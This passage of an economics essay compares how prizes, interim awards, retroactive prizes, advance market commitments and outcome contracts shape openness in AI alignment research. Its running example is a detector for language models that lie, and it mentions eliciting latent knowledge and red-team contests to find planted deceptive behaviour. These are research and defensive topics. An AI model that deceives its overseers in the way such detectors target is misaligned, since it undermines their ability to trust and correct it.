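Delaney also thinks prizes especially suit the new AI donors. Their investments may more than double before they have to pay a winner, and by then AI systems may be able to help judge the entries. Another reader objected that waiting helps only if donors expect a better return than entrants do, because entrants would also rather have the money sooner. Cheaper judging would help openness, since an organiser could then afford to examine datasets and failed approaches as well as finished detectors.

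### Contests for written proposals

Alignment contests have mostly asked for written ideas. In *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) offered $5,000 for new ideas about alignment, with funding from the researcher Paul Christiano. The contest was looser than the lie-detector prize, with no fixed target and up to five winners, and Christiano made the final decision subjectively. Entries had to be first published online between 3 November and 31 December 2017, so even the losing ones were public by the deadline.

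A commenter noticed that this rule gave entrants a reason to wait, since posting early would help later entrants, and asked Christiano to promise credit to early entries that others built on. Mowshowitz and Slepnev offered feedback to people who submitted early, and one entrant posted a draft to get it. At least two others posted in November. At least three entries went online on the last day, which procrastination explains as well as strategy does.

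The loose rules also let the judges reward unfinished work. In the third round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave Vanessa Kosoy the $7,500 first prize for a research agenda, partly because it explained the choice of problems concretely enough for others to debate it. A prize for reaching a fixed target would not have rewarded the agenda. But according to LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, entries fell from 40 in the first round to 37, 12 and then 10, even though the last round paid the most, at $20,000. The same source lists a lack of prestige and the demands on the organisers' time as the main obstacles.

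In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center ran a contest that kept entries private at first. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for training strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report honestly what it knows even when people can't check the answer. A winning strategy had to handle every counterexample the centre had described so far. This was a clever way to set a target, because the centre could not say what a solution would look like but could tell whether it needed a new counterexample to defeat a proposal.

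Entrants sent their proposals to the centre in a shared document. The rules allowed them to publish after the contest, or once the centre had posted a counterexample to the idea. If several entrants had similar ideas, the centre could post the idea during the contest, credit its source and explain why it failed. The remaining contestants could then see which approach to avoid and why, and later entries had to overcome the same counterexample.

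The Alignment Research Center was more guarded about ideas that had done well. In *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, published before the deadline, it announced $70,000 in awards to eight people, but it held back its summaries of the proposals until after 15 February. Contestants could therefore see that others had succeeded, but not how.

Comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals* show how three entrants responded. One asked whether publishing a blog post on the day of submission, so that discussion could begin sooner, would make them ineligible. Another described a proposal after learning that it had not won. A third posted two ideas that the centre had already judged to be covered by existing counterexamples, and asked for an explanation. The last two shared their ideas once those ideas had little chance of winning anything, as the theory would predict, but three comments are too few to generalise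 from.

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. It was surprised by how many entrants had arrived at similar ideas, and most of the proposals explored approaches it had already considered. Delaney's argument predicts this kind of duplication. It may have been worthwhile here, because the contest was also meant to teach newcomers how the centre works, and entrants who reinvented a known idea still learned something. Duplicating a written proposal also takes much less work than labelling several thousand conversations twice.

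Contestants can share credit voluntarily. One researcher, whom the centre had rewarded for work done before the contest, estimated that an earlier public comment by Scott Viteri had doubled the chance of having the idea, and suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the money. But few people would publish a dataset in the hope that a stranger who used it would share a prize with them.

The Alignment Awards, which closed in March 2023, limited entries to 500 words. Like the two earlier contests, they are a weak test of the two-stage model, because someone with a short written idea has little interim work to hide, and a rival can't easily use part of the idea to finish first.

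### Contests in 2026

Alignment prizes in 2026 have been varied and mostly small. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) announced $48,000 for research already finished. AI4D's *Africa AI Safety Prize Competition* (2026) offered $10,000 for tools to monitor AI harms in African communities and to evaluate AI systems for use there, with proposals due in May.

The nonprofit SFC is offering a much larger prize, $5 million to $20 million, to non-government organisations that get leading AI companies to help inspect one another's safety before deployment, under an independent supervisor. According to *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (Yang, 2026), the investor Jaan Tallinn will provide at least $5 million of this. Judges can much more easily confirm that an inspection took place than that a model is aligned, though the inspection's thoroughness will be harder to assess. The companies would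 learn about weaknesses in each other's safeguards, but researchers elsewhere would learn about them only if the supervisor could publish its findings.

Organisers can also make openness a condition of entry. ARC Prize (2026), which has no connection with the Alignment Research Center, runs a contest for AI systems that solve unfamiliar reasoning tasks. Anyone can use its public data, but contestants must make their solutions open source to access the private evaluations and compete for the prize money.

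A lie-detector prize with the same condition would make the winning detector public. But if teams had to publish only when they submitted a finished detector, the prize would not make the dataset public any sooner. In the two-stage project, both teams would still withhold their datasets until one of them won, and the losing team would not have to publish anything because it would have no finished detector to submit.

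## Rewards for partial progress and for past work

An organiser can remove the incentive to hide the dataset by paying part of the prize for publishing it. Two equal teams will share if the reward for the dataset is more than a quarter of the reward for the detector, or more than a fifth of the total. For the $5 million lie-detector prize, the organiser would pay a little over $1 million to the first team to publish its labelled conversations and the rest to the first team with a working detector. If publishing first also brings $200,000 in outside credit for the dataset and $400,000 for the detector, as in the earlier example, the organiser needs to pay only slightly more than $920,000 for the dataset.

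The split saves two months on average, but the organiser loses some protection against failure. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that nobody will build a detector that meets the target. A single prize then costs $3 million on average. With the split prize, the organiser pays $1 million for the dataset even if nobody builds the detector, so the average cost rises to $3.4 million. A funder who expects other projects to use the dataset may think it is worth the extra $400,000.

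Paying much more than a fifth for the dataset would draw effort away from the detector. Siderius and Mostagir find that a planner directing everyone's work would put at least as many researchers on a later stage as on an earlier one, because work close to the finish brings benefits soonest. The organiser should therefore move only enough money to the dataset to secure sharing and leave the rest on the detector.

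### Stages that nobody listed

All this assumes that the organiser knew the two stages before the contest began, which is rarely possible in alignment projects. Suppose a team discovers after four months that models told to lie show different internal activity from models that lie unprompted. It then spends three months finding a way to produce unprompted lies on demand. Every later detector will need this method, but the prize rules don't cover it, so publishing it earns no prize money. The sharing condition therefore fails for that stage, and the team does better by keeping the method private.

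An organiser could reserve part of the purse for useful results that the rules did not foresee. Judges would pay for them in proportion to their difficulty, which is easier to estimate once somebody has done the work. If the whole project took one team 21 months, a method that took three of those months would earn a seventh of the purse, or about $714,000. But teams would have to trust in advance that the judges would be that generous.

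Judges also need to know who contributed what. Banerjee and colleagues recommend dividing a large project into many small tasks and cite the Polymath project as a precedent. Polymath published its first results under a collective pseudonym, then began listing individual contributions on its wiki. A similar public record for the lie detector would let judges pay the person who noticed the mislabelled answers as well as the team that labelled the conversations.

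### When to announce progress

When an organiser pays an interim award, the other contestants also learn that someone has completed a stage. Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir (2019), in *Designing Dynamic Contests*, study when the organiser should release that news. In their model, as in Song and Zhao's, two teams can quit a costly two-stage race at any time, and nobody knows whether the first stage is possible.

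Suppose there is an even chance that a useful dataset is possible. If it is, a team needs six months on average to build it and another twelve for the detector. After six months of work, one team still has no dataset. The table shows the probability that team should assign to a dataset being possible, assuming both teams have kept working and nobody has claimed the final prize.

| Design | What the organiser announces about datasets | Estimated chance that a dataset is possible |
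|---|---|---|
| Live leaderboard | Any success, at once | 12 percent if nobody has succeeded |
| Single grand prize | Nothing | 24 percent |
| Six-month silent period | Nothing until month six, then any success so far | 24 percent just before the announcement, then 100 or 12 percent |

Teams become pessimistic faster under the leaderboard because each team knows that its rival has failed too. Bimpikis and colleagues compare designs with the same expected budget and find that the grand prize is more likely to produce a finished product, because teams keep trying for longer. When the leaderboard does produce one, it does so sooner on average. Under the grand prize, a team may quit without learning that its rival has already completed the first stage, and the rival must then finish alone.

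The proposed design combines an interim award with a silent period. A team earns the award by completing the first stage before the silence ends, and the two teams split it if both succeed. The silence should end when a team with no results is about to give up. If either team has succeeded by then, the organiser announces it and both teams continue; otherwise both stop.

This design always beats the leaderboard when both offer the same final prize and that prize is just large enough to keep the slower team competing. It also beats the grand prize if the first stage is unlikely to succeed and the second takes far longer than the first. The proof of this second result doesn't cover the lie detector, whose second stage takes only twice as long as the first.

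Bimpikis and colleagues aim to keep teams working rather than to get them to share. Like a published score, the announcement doesn't release the dataset itself. In the example, if a dataset is possible, there is about a one in three chance that both teams will build one within the six months.

Releasing the dataset along with the announcement would also make it cheaper to keep the slower team in the contest. Write c for a team's monthly cost, and λ and μ for its monthly rates of success on the dataset and the detector. Ignoring any preference for earlier payment, a team without a dataset will keep chasing a rival that has one only if the detector prize is at least

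(c/μ) × (1 + 2μ/λ).

At a cost of $50,000 a month, that comes to $1.2 million. If the organiser publishes the dataset, the slower team can start on the detector immediately, and the threshold falls to c/μ, or $600,000. Publication drove out the weaker microbiologist in the earlier example, but there the second stage had a starting cost and the researchers differed in ability. Here the teams are equal and can stop paying at any time. The organiser would still have to make the interim award large enough to persuade the first team to hand over its dataset.

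### Contests that opened their entries

Two studies compare contests where people could read each other's unfinished solutions with contests where they could not. Boudreau and Lakhani's *Cumulative Innovation and Open Disclosure of Intermediate Results* (2013) describes an experiment that divided 733 participants into matched groups to work on a computational biology problem. Under the contest rules, some groups disclosed intermediate solutions during the contest, while others kept theirs secret until the end.

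Fewer people took part under open disclosure, and they put in less effort. Their solutions were still better on average, because they concentrated on the approaches that were already performing best. Under secrecy, contestants tried a wider range of approaches, and their solutions varied more in quality.

Boudreau and Lakhani set the disclosure rule for each group, so contestants could not choose the one that suited them, and the differences between groups probably come from disclosure itself. But the contest used a single problem with a score that a computer could calculate, and seeing a rival's code is most useful when anyone can tell at once whether a change has improved it.

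A higher average also matters less to a funder who needs only one good detector. Suppose 50 open entries average 70 points with a standard deviation of 5, and 50 secret entries average 65 with a standard deviation of 10. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the best open entry would score about 81 on average and the best secret entry about 87. With a smaller difference in spread, the open group could have both the higher average and the higher expected best score. A funder choosing between the two rules therefore needs to know how much the entries will vary as well as how good they will be on average.

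The newer evidence covers more contests but has no random assignment. Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, studied how often people set new records in nine areas, including materials science and Formula 1 racing. Their evidence on disclosure comes from 19 programming competitions with 45,914 entries. The problems were NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently, so contestants looked for good approximate solutions. In the early competitions, everyone could see every entry immediately. The later ones hid entries for the first two days, then made them visible to everyone.

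Yin and Wang compared the hidden phase of the later competitions with the same period in the open ones and with the open phase that followed. Contestants set about 2.3 times as many records in open phases. Their explanation is that contestants can make small changes to the best entry once they can see it. When it is hidden, most have to improve a weaker entry of their own or try something completely new.

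The difference between early and late competitions could also reflect different problems or contestants. Comparing phases of the same competition avoids that difficulty, but the third day still differs from the first. Records generally become rarer as attempts accumulate, so an increase in records after two days is more striking than one at the start. Part of the increase may still be a temporary rush, as everyone sees the leading entry for the first time and tries the obvious improvements.

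The number of records is also a poor measure of the final answer's quality. A contest that climbs from 60 points to 70 in ten small steps sets ten times as many records as one that jumps from 60 to 75 in a single step, but it ends with a worse result. If an open contest draws everyone towards the same approach, as Boudreau and Lakhani observed, it could produce many small gains and miss a better approach.

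In the closed data-science competitions that Yin and Wang studied, where the best entry stays hidden, the current record holder kept setting records at a nearly constant rate over long stretches. For everyone else, the rate fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of attempts already made, so an outsider's chance of setting a record at the thousandth attempt was about a tenth of the chance at the hundredth. Record holders may be more skilled, but they can also see the solution that everyone else is trying to beat. A company that keeps the best lie detector to itself would have the same advantage.

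In both studies, the contest rules required disclosure, so contestants couldn't enter without sharing their entries. The results therefore help show what a funder gains by enforcing openness, but not whether an interim award would persuade a team to release a dataset it could have kept private.

### Payment in exchange for publication

The Netflix Prize offered awards for partial progress. Bimpikis and colleagues note that the first required an improvement of only 1 percent, a tenth of the main prize's threshold. Netflix paid $50,000 progress awards in 2007 and 2008 and required each winner to publish a description of its method, so rivals could build on the leading approach while the main prize was still open.

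The $50,000 annual awards were small compared with the $1 million final prize. If each year's progress had been as hard as the final stage, an annual award would have satisfied the sharing condition only if no team had more than 5 percent of the field's total ability. The annual awards also gave the leading team no reason to publish between awards. The team that won the final prize in 2009 was a merger of three former competitors, which could exchange unpublished methods with one another and withhold them from everyone else.

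ARC Prize requires teams to open-source their solutions to win prizes, a rule that still applies in 2026. In the 2024 contest, MindsAI achieved the highest score on the hidden test, 55.5 percent, but chose not to release its code and so gave up its claim to the prize. According to the organisers' technical report, the top award went to a team that had scored 53.5 percent and published its solution. The winning system that anyone could study was therefore slightly weaker than MindsAI's.

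A rule that winners must publish makes each team choose between the prize and secrecy. A university group with no product to sell will usually take the money. A company that expects to earn $20 million from its detector won't publish it for $5 million, so the rule may exclude some of the strongest entrants. The rule should be easier to enforce for a dataset, which usually has less commercial value than the finished product. The organiser can also withhold payment until the files are public, under a licence that allows reuse, and another group has confirmed that they work.

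Delaney suggests extending interim prizes to "promising failures", again on condition that the team shares what it found. If four other groups would each have spent $150,000 repeating the lie-detector team's dead end, a $50,000 award for reporting it would save them $600,000 in total. The risk is that people will try things they expect to fail just to collect the award. An organiser could limit this by paying only for approaches that independent researchers had considered worth trying beforehand.

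### Prizes for finished research

A retroactive prize doesn't need a list of stages, because the judges can already see which results mattered. It can also reward researchers who never entered a contest.

The Corrigibility Research Fund began awarding such prizes in 2026. Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let people correct, redirect or shut it down. Peter McCluskey donated money to start the fund, and the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure houses it. Max Harms, who works at the research institute MIRI, manages it as an unpaid volunteer. He gave out $27,000 for existing work in July and announced another $48,000 on 30 September. According to Harms, the two rounds rewarded about two dozen researchers, which works out at roughly $3,100 each. Rubi Hudson received $14,000 for a method of constructing goals that allow for later changes.

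The fund's prize rules favour publicly posted work, which is easier to find. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) says that Harms looks for candidates on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and preprint servers, and accepts suggestions by email. Prizes require no application, so researchers don't have to describe their next experiment to a reviewer. Applicants for the fund's ordinary grants do submit proposals, which other grantmakers may see unless the applicants ask for confidentiality.

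Prizes on this scale can make it worthwhile to write up a leftover result, but they are unlikely to persuade a team to release a dataset that might help a rival win a job or a large grant. The 2026 awards came too late to influence anyone who had finished a project before the fund existed. Harms calls them "more ad-hoc than I'd like" and hopes future prizes will be "regular, predictable, and large". The fund plans to award more than $60,000 in December, but it needs further donations to continue after that.

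The sharing condition shows how confident researchers would have to be of receiving a retroactive prize. Suppose a team would gain $400,000 in outside credit from publishing the detector first and nothing from publishing the dataset first. The team will share if it expects the dataset to bring in more than $100,000. A $200,000 retroactive prize for the first published dataset is therefore enough only if the team thinks its chance of being paid is better than one in two. If the judges are just as likely to also award $200,000 for the detector, the chance has to be better than two in three, because a head start on the detector is then worth more.

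Judges must also credit whoever published first. Suppose one team releases a dataset in March, and another then produces dated files proving that it had built one in January. Rewarding the second team would seem fair, since it did the work first, but it would teach everyone that they can keep a dataset private and still collect a prize meant to discourage secrecy.

For the 2026 prizes, Harms deliberately passed over several important thinkers on corrigibility, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, in favour of recent work by less established people. That is sensible with $48,000 to spend, and well-known researchers usually have other sources of money. But if larger funds did the same, a researcher whose early result became famous would be less likely to receive a prize for it.

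Repeated judging could help, because an early result often looks minor until someone else builds on it. The Corrigibility Research Fund allows the same work to win more than once, possibly in later years. A reader of Delaney's post proposed a much larger version, the Rolling Hindsight prize, for whoever did most to make "things go well" in a given year. It would cover ten years of work, starting with 2027. Ten juries would judge each year's work, the first after one year and the last after ten. Each jury would have $10 million to give to one winner or divide among several, so the prize would cost $1 billion in total, with annual payments peaking at $100 million in the eleventh year.

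Under this scheme, a jury meeting in 2028 might see only several thousand labelled conversations released the year before, while a jury meeting in 2032 could see whether anyone had used them to build a working detector. The scheme would also reward a team for publishing its dataset and detector in different years, because each would then compete for a separate sum. For the same reason, a team that finished a dataset in December might hold it until January if it expected less competition the following year.

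But most of the reward would arrive years after the work. A researcher who values money 20 percent less for each year of delay would value the ten awards for a single year's work, which total $100 million, at about $36 million. A team that needs to pay salaries now can't wait for the awards. Harms hopes to encourage partnerships in which investors finance research in return for a share of later prizes. These investors would want the work to be visible to judges, but they would also have to believe that the prizes would still exist.

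### Whether AI models can do the judging

A hundred juries would take a lot of expert time unless AI models could do some of the judging. Baig, Joren and Benton tested a related skill in *TASTE* (August 2026) by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals and comparing the answers with experts' judgements. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and an estimated 77 percent for humans.

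With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score 60 percent or better about one time in twenty-five. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026. Two scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, scored below chance. Being good at research does not seem to make a model good at recognising the research that experts will value.

Judging finished work should be easier than judging proposals, since its effects are at least partly visible. But designers of retroactive prizes can't assume this, and even human judges evidently disagree about many proposals. For now, AI models may be more useful for tracing how researchers used a result. A model could search published code for every detector trained on the labelled conversations and give the judges a list, leaving them to decide how much the dataset had contributed.

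## Advance market commitments

A retroactive prize needs judges who can tell which research mattered. An advance market commitment leaves part of that judgement to customers, because a supplier collects the subsidy only when customers buy its product.

The best-known example began in 2007, when five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was then killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) explains that a manufacturer whose vaccine met the specification could compete for a ten-year contract to supply poor countries at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, it received part of the $1.5 billion as a top-up on the price of its first doses (see also Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011, *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment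 For Pneumococcal Vaccines*).

Each manufacturer's share of the fund depended on how much it promised to produce. Poor countries were expected to need 200 million doses a year, so a promise of 30 million a year earned 15 percent of the fund, or $225 million. GSK and Pfizer each made that promise in 2010 and later increased it. With a simple subsidy per dose, a sole supplier could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, though more slowly.

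The promise has to come before the company invests because of what economists call the hold-up problem. This problem is central to the formal model in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022). Once a company has paid for its research and its factory, buyers can push the price down towards the cost of making each dose. A company that expects this invests too little, or nothing. A team developing a lie detector would have the same worry if only a handful of AI companies could buy it.

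### What the vaccine commitment caused

By 2020, three pneumococcal vaccines had qualified, and more than 150 million children had received one. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccines saved 700,000 lives. Some of those lives would probably have been saved without the AMC, and Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they "lack a valid counterfactual".

The three economists' best available comparison is with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi, the alliance that ran the AMC, bought over a similar period without an AMC. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine. At the rotavirus vaccine's slower pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine. But the two vaccines may have differed in other ways that affected how fast countries adopted them. All three economists helped to design the AMC.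 *Unjournal Evals*, a summary of outside reviews of their paper, recommends further checks on the estimates.

Activists have objected that $3.50 a dose was more than the vaccine cost to make. Kremer and colleagues reply that donors had to offer enough to persuade companies to take part, which may be well above the manufacturing cost. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4 percent risk that the companies would refuse. They concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both stayed when the price fell to $2.90.

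For alignment, a more important limitation is that the vaccines were already in late-stage trials when donors made their pledge. The AMC is therefore evidence about how to get companies to build factories and supply poor countries, but it provides little evidence about whether a promise of future sales can lead to a discovery.

Kremer and colleagues distinguish between products that are close to market and those that are distant. For a close product, most of the research is finished and the main problem is production capacity. Donors can read the trial results, though the manufacturer still knows more about its own costs. For a distant product, researchers may know much better than donors whether the technology will work, and nobody can describe the finished product precisely. Kremer and colleagues therefore want buyers of distant products to pay part of the price, so that donors don't subsidise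 something that meets the specification but nobody wants.

They think products far from completion might bring larger benefits, but expect politics to favour those close to it. A company with a nearly finished product has more reason to lobby for an advance market commitment, and for a specification that fits its own approach and excludes its rivals'.

### What a second supplier costs the first

An AMC can pay several suppliers, so coming second is worth something. Suppose the team with the labelled conversations is certain to build a detector that qualifies. It earns 100 if it is the only supplier, and 50 if a rival also qualifies. If it withholds the dataset, the rival has a 40 percent chance of qualifying, and the team expects

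0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80.

If publishing the dataset raises the rival's chance to 70 percent, the team expects only 65. Publication therefore costs it 15.

If the winner takes the whole prize of 100, the cost of publishing depends on how often a successful rival would finish first. The assumption behind the table is that publication makes the rival more likely to succeed but doesn't change how often a successful rival finishes first.

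| How often a successful rival finishes first | Cost of publishing under the prize | Cost of publishing under the AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 15 |
| Half the time | 15 | 15 |
| Always | 30 | 15 |

A team that is likely to lose the race gives up less by publishing under the AMC than under the prize, because it will still have sales if it comes second. A team far ahead would lose nothing by publishing under the prize, because its rival can't catch up, but it still loses 15 under the AMC, because the rival only has to qualify eventually.

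The AMC also gives suppliers a reason to keep secrets after they have developed a product. A prize winner can publish everything the next day and keep the money, but a supplier with a ten-year contract has sales to protect and may want to hide the methods that make its detector cheaper to run than a competitor's. When the Serum Institute of India became the third pneumococcal vaccine supplier in 2019, it reportedly offered its vaccine at $2 a dose, while the first two were charging $2.90.

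Donors could remove part of this incentive by reserving money for each supplier. If they set aside 80 for each of two suppliers, the first would receive 80 whatever its rival did, so publishing the dataset would not reduce its subsidy. The donors would spend 136 on average, instead of 100. The pneumococcal AMC similarly held back funds for later tenders, which may have encouraged the Serum Institute to enter. Kremer and colleagues warn that, for distant products, rewarding a series of entrants weakens the incentive to be first and can raise the total cost substantially.

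Paying for the dataset directly would be cheaper. An award of slightly more than 15 for publishing it would make up for the team's expected loss, bringing the donors' total to about 115. If a rival might publish its own dataset first and claim the award, a smaller award would be enough.

### Restricted data in the human genome

The sequencing of the human genome gives some idea of what a field loses when a supplier restricts an interim result. A gene's sequence is useful mainly for further research, such as finding out which diseases the gene affects and developing tests for them. Two groups sequenced the genome at about the same time under very different rules, and *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams 2010) uses this difference to compare what happened afterwards to the genes each group sequenced.

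In 1996, the publicly funded Human Genome Project adopted the Bermuda rules, which required its laboratories to post sequences on an open website within 24 hours. The rules replaced an American policy that had allowed six months. Laboratories that broke them could expect the violation to count against them in later grant reviews, so the funders were using the prospect of the next grant to reward early release, as in the earlier example of two teams competing for a grant.

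Celera, a private company, began sequencing in 1999 and disclosed a draft in 2001. Anyone could view its data, and academics could use it freely for non-commercial research. But users could not redistribute the data, and companies had to negotiate a licence for any commercial product. Pharmaceutical companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, although they knew that the public project would release the same genes by 2003. Celera's founder, Craig Venter, said they "didn't want to wait for it."

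Celera was the first to sequence 1,682 of the 27,882 genes that Williams studied. By 2009, these genes had an average of 1.2 publications each about their links to diseases and other traits, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. Only 3 percent had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others.

Celera's genes may also have been less promising from the start, because part of the public project deliberately sequenced medically important genes first. Williams adjusted for how much scientists had published about each gene before 2001 and still found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by roughly 20 to 30 percent.

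Two further comparisons avoid most of this problem. In the first, Williams followed the same genes over time and found that publications rose in the first year after the restrictions ended, then stayed at the higher level. The second used only Celera's genes, of which the public project released 1,047 in 2002 and 635 in 2003. Earlier scientific interest did not predict which genes came first. Scientists knew less about the 2003 group for years afterwards. The data are consistent with an extra year of restrictions setting research on a gene back by a year throughout the period Williams studied.

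If competition from Celera sped up the sequencing of the whole genome, that benefit could still outweigh the harm to research on 6 percent of the genes. The public project moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera entered the race. Williams suggests that it might have been better to pay Celera a lump sum and put its data in the public domain.

Celera's restrictions were mild compared with complete secrecy, so hiding the labelled conversations might do more damage. But a gene's sequence never goes out of date and researchers in many fields can use it, whereas a dataset of lies from 2026 models would be useful to fewer people and for less time. Even a year of restrictions could cover most of the period in which anyone wanted the dataset.

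### Disclosure in the carbon-removal commitment

Donors can also require disclosure in the terms of an AMC. Frontier, a coalition of companies that buys permanent carbon removal, borrowed the AMC model from vaccines in 2022. Its members had committed $1.8 billion by June 2026, according to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026). Frontier offers three kinds of support, with different rules on sharing.

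| Support | Typical size | When Frontier's buyers pay | What the recipient must share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | $250,000 to $750,000 | Partly in advance, partly at milestones | Research outcomes and relevant data |
| Prepurchase | $250,000 to $1.5 million | In advance | Data, under principles agreed with Frontier |
| Offtake agreement | $10 million to $50 million | On delivery | Findings with the buyer on request, in confidence |

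Under the terms in *Apply for innovation funds*, Frontier also publishes part of each full application for the two smaller kinds of support. The published part includes the project description, a summary of costs and the method for measuring how much carbon the project removes. In 2022 Frontier published prepurchase applications in full. It now keeps the detailed cost spreadsheet confidential, along with any other section not marked for publication.

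Most of the money comes with much weaker requirements. Of the $264 million that Frontier's buyers contracted in 2025, $254 million went to offtake agreements, according to Frontier's *Annual update 2025*. Frontier's *Offtake agreement template* (2025) keeps most information that the supplier gives the buyer confidential until five years after the contract ends. The buyer can ask for copies of research findings but can't normally publish them without the supplier's consent. Suppliers appear to be free under the confidentiality clause to publish their own findings, but the template doesn't require it.

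The template makes an exception for measurement. The protocol's requirements and the supplier's performance under it are not confidential, and buyers may announce delays and failures to deliver. For the lie detector, the same terms would let outsiders check the test for mistakes and see the scores, but not use the training data.

Frontier has more discretion than a strict AMC would allow. It doesn't promise to buy from everyone who meets its criteria, and may turn down a good project if it has already bought too much of the same kind, according to Frontier's *Apply*. Its larger purchases are therefore closer to outcome-contingent contracts with chosen suppliers. This discretion also lets Frontier favour openness without requiring it. For an offtake, it ideally wants the supplier to have published data on the project's ecosystem effects and responded to scientists' criticisms.

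It is too early to tell how well Frontier's approach works. According to Frontier's *Progress*, suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons by October 2026, about 5 percent of the amount contracted. Frontier plans to concentrate its new money on 10 to 15 companies. Larger contracts may help those companies build, but they would also give a few suppliers more to protect.

### Possible commitments for AI safety

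As of early December 2026, no funder appears to have made a binding advance market commitment for an AI safety product. Anthropic has joined one for carbon removal, as a buyer in Frontier's June funding round. Quartz (2026) described this as Anthropic's first climate-related deal.

Proposals from 2026 would extend advance market commitments to interpretability tools and outside audits, with donors topping up the price that AI companies pay. Delaney considers verification hardware more promising than alignment, because engineers can specify it in much more detail. Donors could commit to buying a set number of devices that retrofit a data centre so it can run AI models but not train new ones. These could help governments check that a data centre is keeping to an agreement not to train more powerful models.

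| Product | Likely buyers | A possible specification |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability tool, such as a lie detector | AI companies | Finds deception that the supplier did not know about, at a set running cost |
| Audit service | AI companies, insurers or regulators | Finds most of the faults that independent testers have planted |
| Verification device | Governments or data-centre operators | Runs models at a set speed, blocks training and resists tampering |

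A competition run by the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences suggests how donors could specify the lie detector. It pits red teams against blue teams, which must use interpretability tools to find deceptive behaviour they have not been told about. An AMC could use a similar blind test, but its donors would be committing years ahead, and passing a test on today's models might be weak evidence that a detector would work on later ones. Promising to update the test would bring back the hold-up problem, because suppliers would have to trust donors not to make it unreasonably hard once the research money was spent.

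A government that helps pay for a vaccine wants one that works, but an AI company that pays for its own audit may prefer a lenient auditor. Donors therefore can't infer much about an audit's quality from the company's willingness to buy it. A regulator, or an insurer that would have to cover the damage, would be a better customer. A company could still refuse access to its models, and an AMC could not force it to agree.

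Verification devices may have no buyers until governments reach an agreement that requires them. An AMC could finance a stock of devices in advance, so that governments could put an agreement into effect without waiting for devices to be manufactured. It might also produce more openness than an AMC for software. A government is unlikely to trust a sealed device that a rival country designed, so donors could reasonably insist on published designs. But a published design might help someone defeat the device, and the specification would have to allow for that.

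The vaccine experience is more relevant to hardware and audits than to lie detectors. Someone has to manufacture devices and train auditors, so a promise to buy in quantity can increase supply. Copying a finished detector costs almost nothing, although running it on every conversation may be expensive. Once a good detector exists, donors could buy the rights outright and release it with its dataset, as Williams suggests might have been done with Celera's genes. An AMC would instead keep paying suppliers for each use, so they would still have a reason to keep the detector secret.

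Many alignment results could never qualify for an advance market commitment because they are not products. Examples include the three-month dead end in the lie-detector project, an explanation of why the classifier fails on large models, and a proof that a certain training method can't make a model honest. These results may be valuable to everyone, but nobody needs to buy them twice. A researcher who describes a dead end clearly enough for a customer to judge its worth has usually already revealed the result.

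An AMC pays nothing for such results, and a team can lose money by sharing them. In the earlier example, the team would lose 5 by reporting the dead end if that raised the rival's chance of qualifying from 40 to 50 percent. Donors would have to pay for this work separately. Kremer and colleagues intended AMCs to supplement push funding, and the Serum Institute's vaccine received a good deal of it. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* (Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim, 2025) also concludes that AMCs need other support. For the lie detector, donors could fund the dataset with a grant that carries a release rule like the one agreed in Bermuda, and use the AMC to subsidise the detectors that teams build from it.

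## Contracts that pay for measured outcomes

An advance market commitment (AMC) needs customers, and many alignment results will never have any. An outcome-contingent contract can still pay for those results, because the funder and a named team agree in advance on the result, how to measure it and a price.

Suppose the lie-detector contract described earlier pays $100,000 for each percentage point by which the team cuts undetected lies on the agreed test. This differs from a prize because nobody else can collect the money. The team can also negotiate before signing, for example by asking for access to certain models or pointing out a flaw in the test, whereas prize contestants have to accept the organiser's rules. The contract differs from a grant with reporting duties because a grantee who works hard and fails can usually keep the money, while a contractor who fails keeps only what the funder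 paid on signing or for earlier milestones.

Funders can spread payments out by tying them to milestones. LanzaTech, which makes fuel from waste gases, can receive up to £24,961,000 from a UK authority as one of its projects reaches milestones. Its British subsidiary supplies regular progress reports, and the authority can demand repayment with interest if the subsidiary defaults.

In a social impact bond, investors pay for the work, and the funder repays them with a return if it succeeds. The best-known early example, launched in 2010, tied investors' returns to reoffending among men released from Peterborough prison in England. Investors' money lets a small team take on a contract it could not finance itself. Investors owed only the funder's repayment have little reason to keep the detector secret afterwards, but those who also own part of the team will want to protect its sales.

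### One contractor, two contractors, or a shared result

Suppose one team has a $5 million contract for a working detector, and the funder will pay even if other groups have already built one. Publishing the dataset doesn't change that payment, so the decision depends on outside credit. If credit for the detector is worth $400,000, as in the earlier example, credit for the dataset has to be worth only $100,000 for the team to share it, compared with $1.35 million under a $5 million prize. An exclusive contract therefore does much less damage to existing openness than a prize of the same size. But a team that doesn't care about outside credit has no reason to publish, and a private dataset will help it win the next contract.

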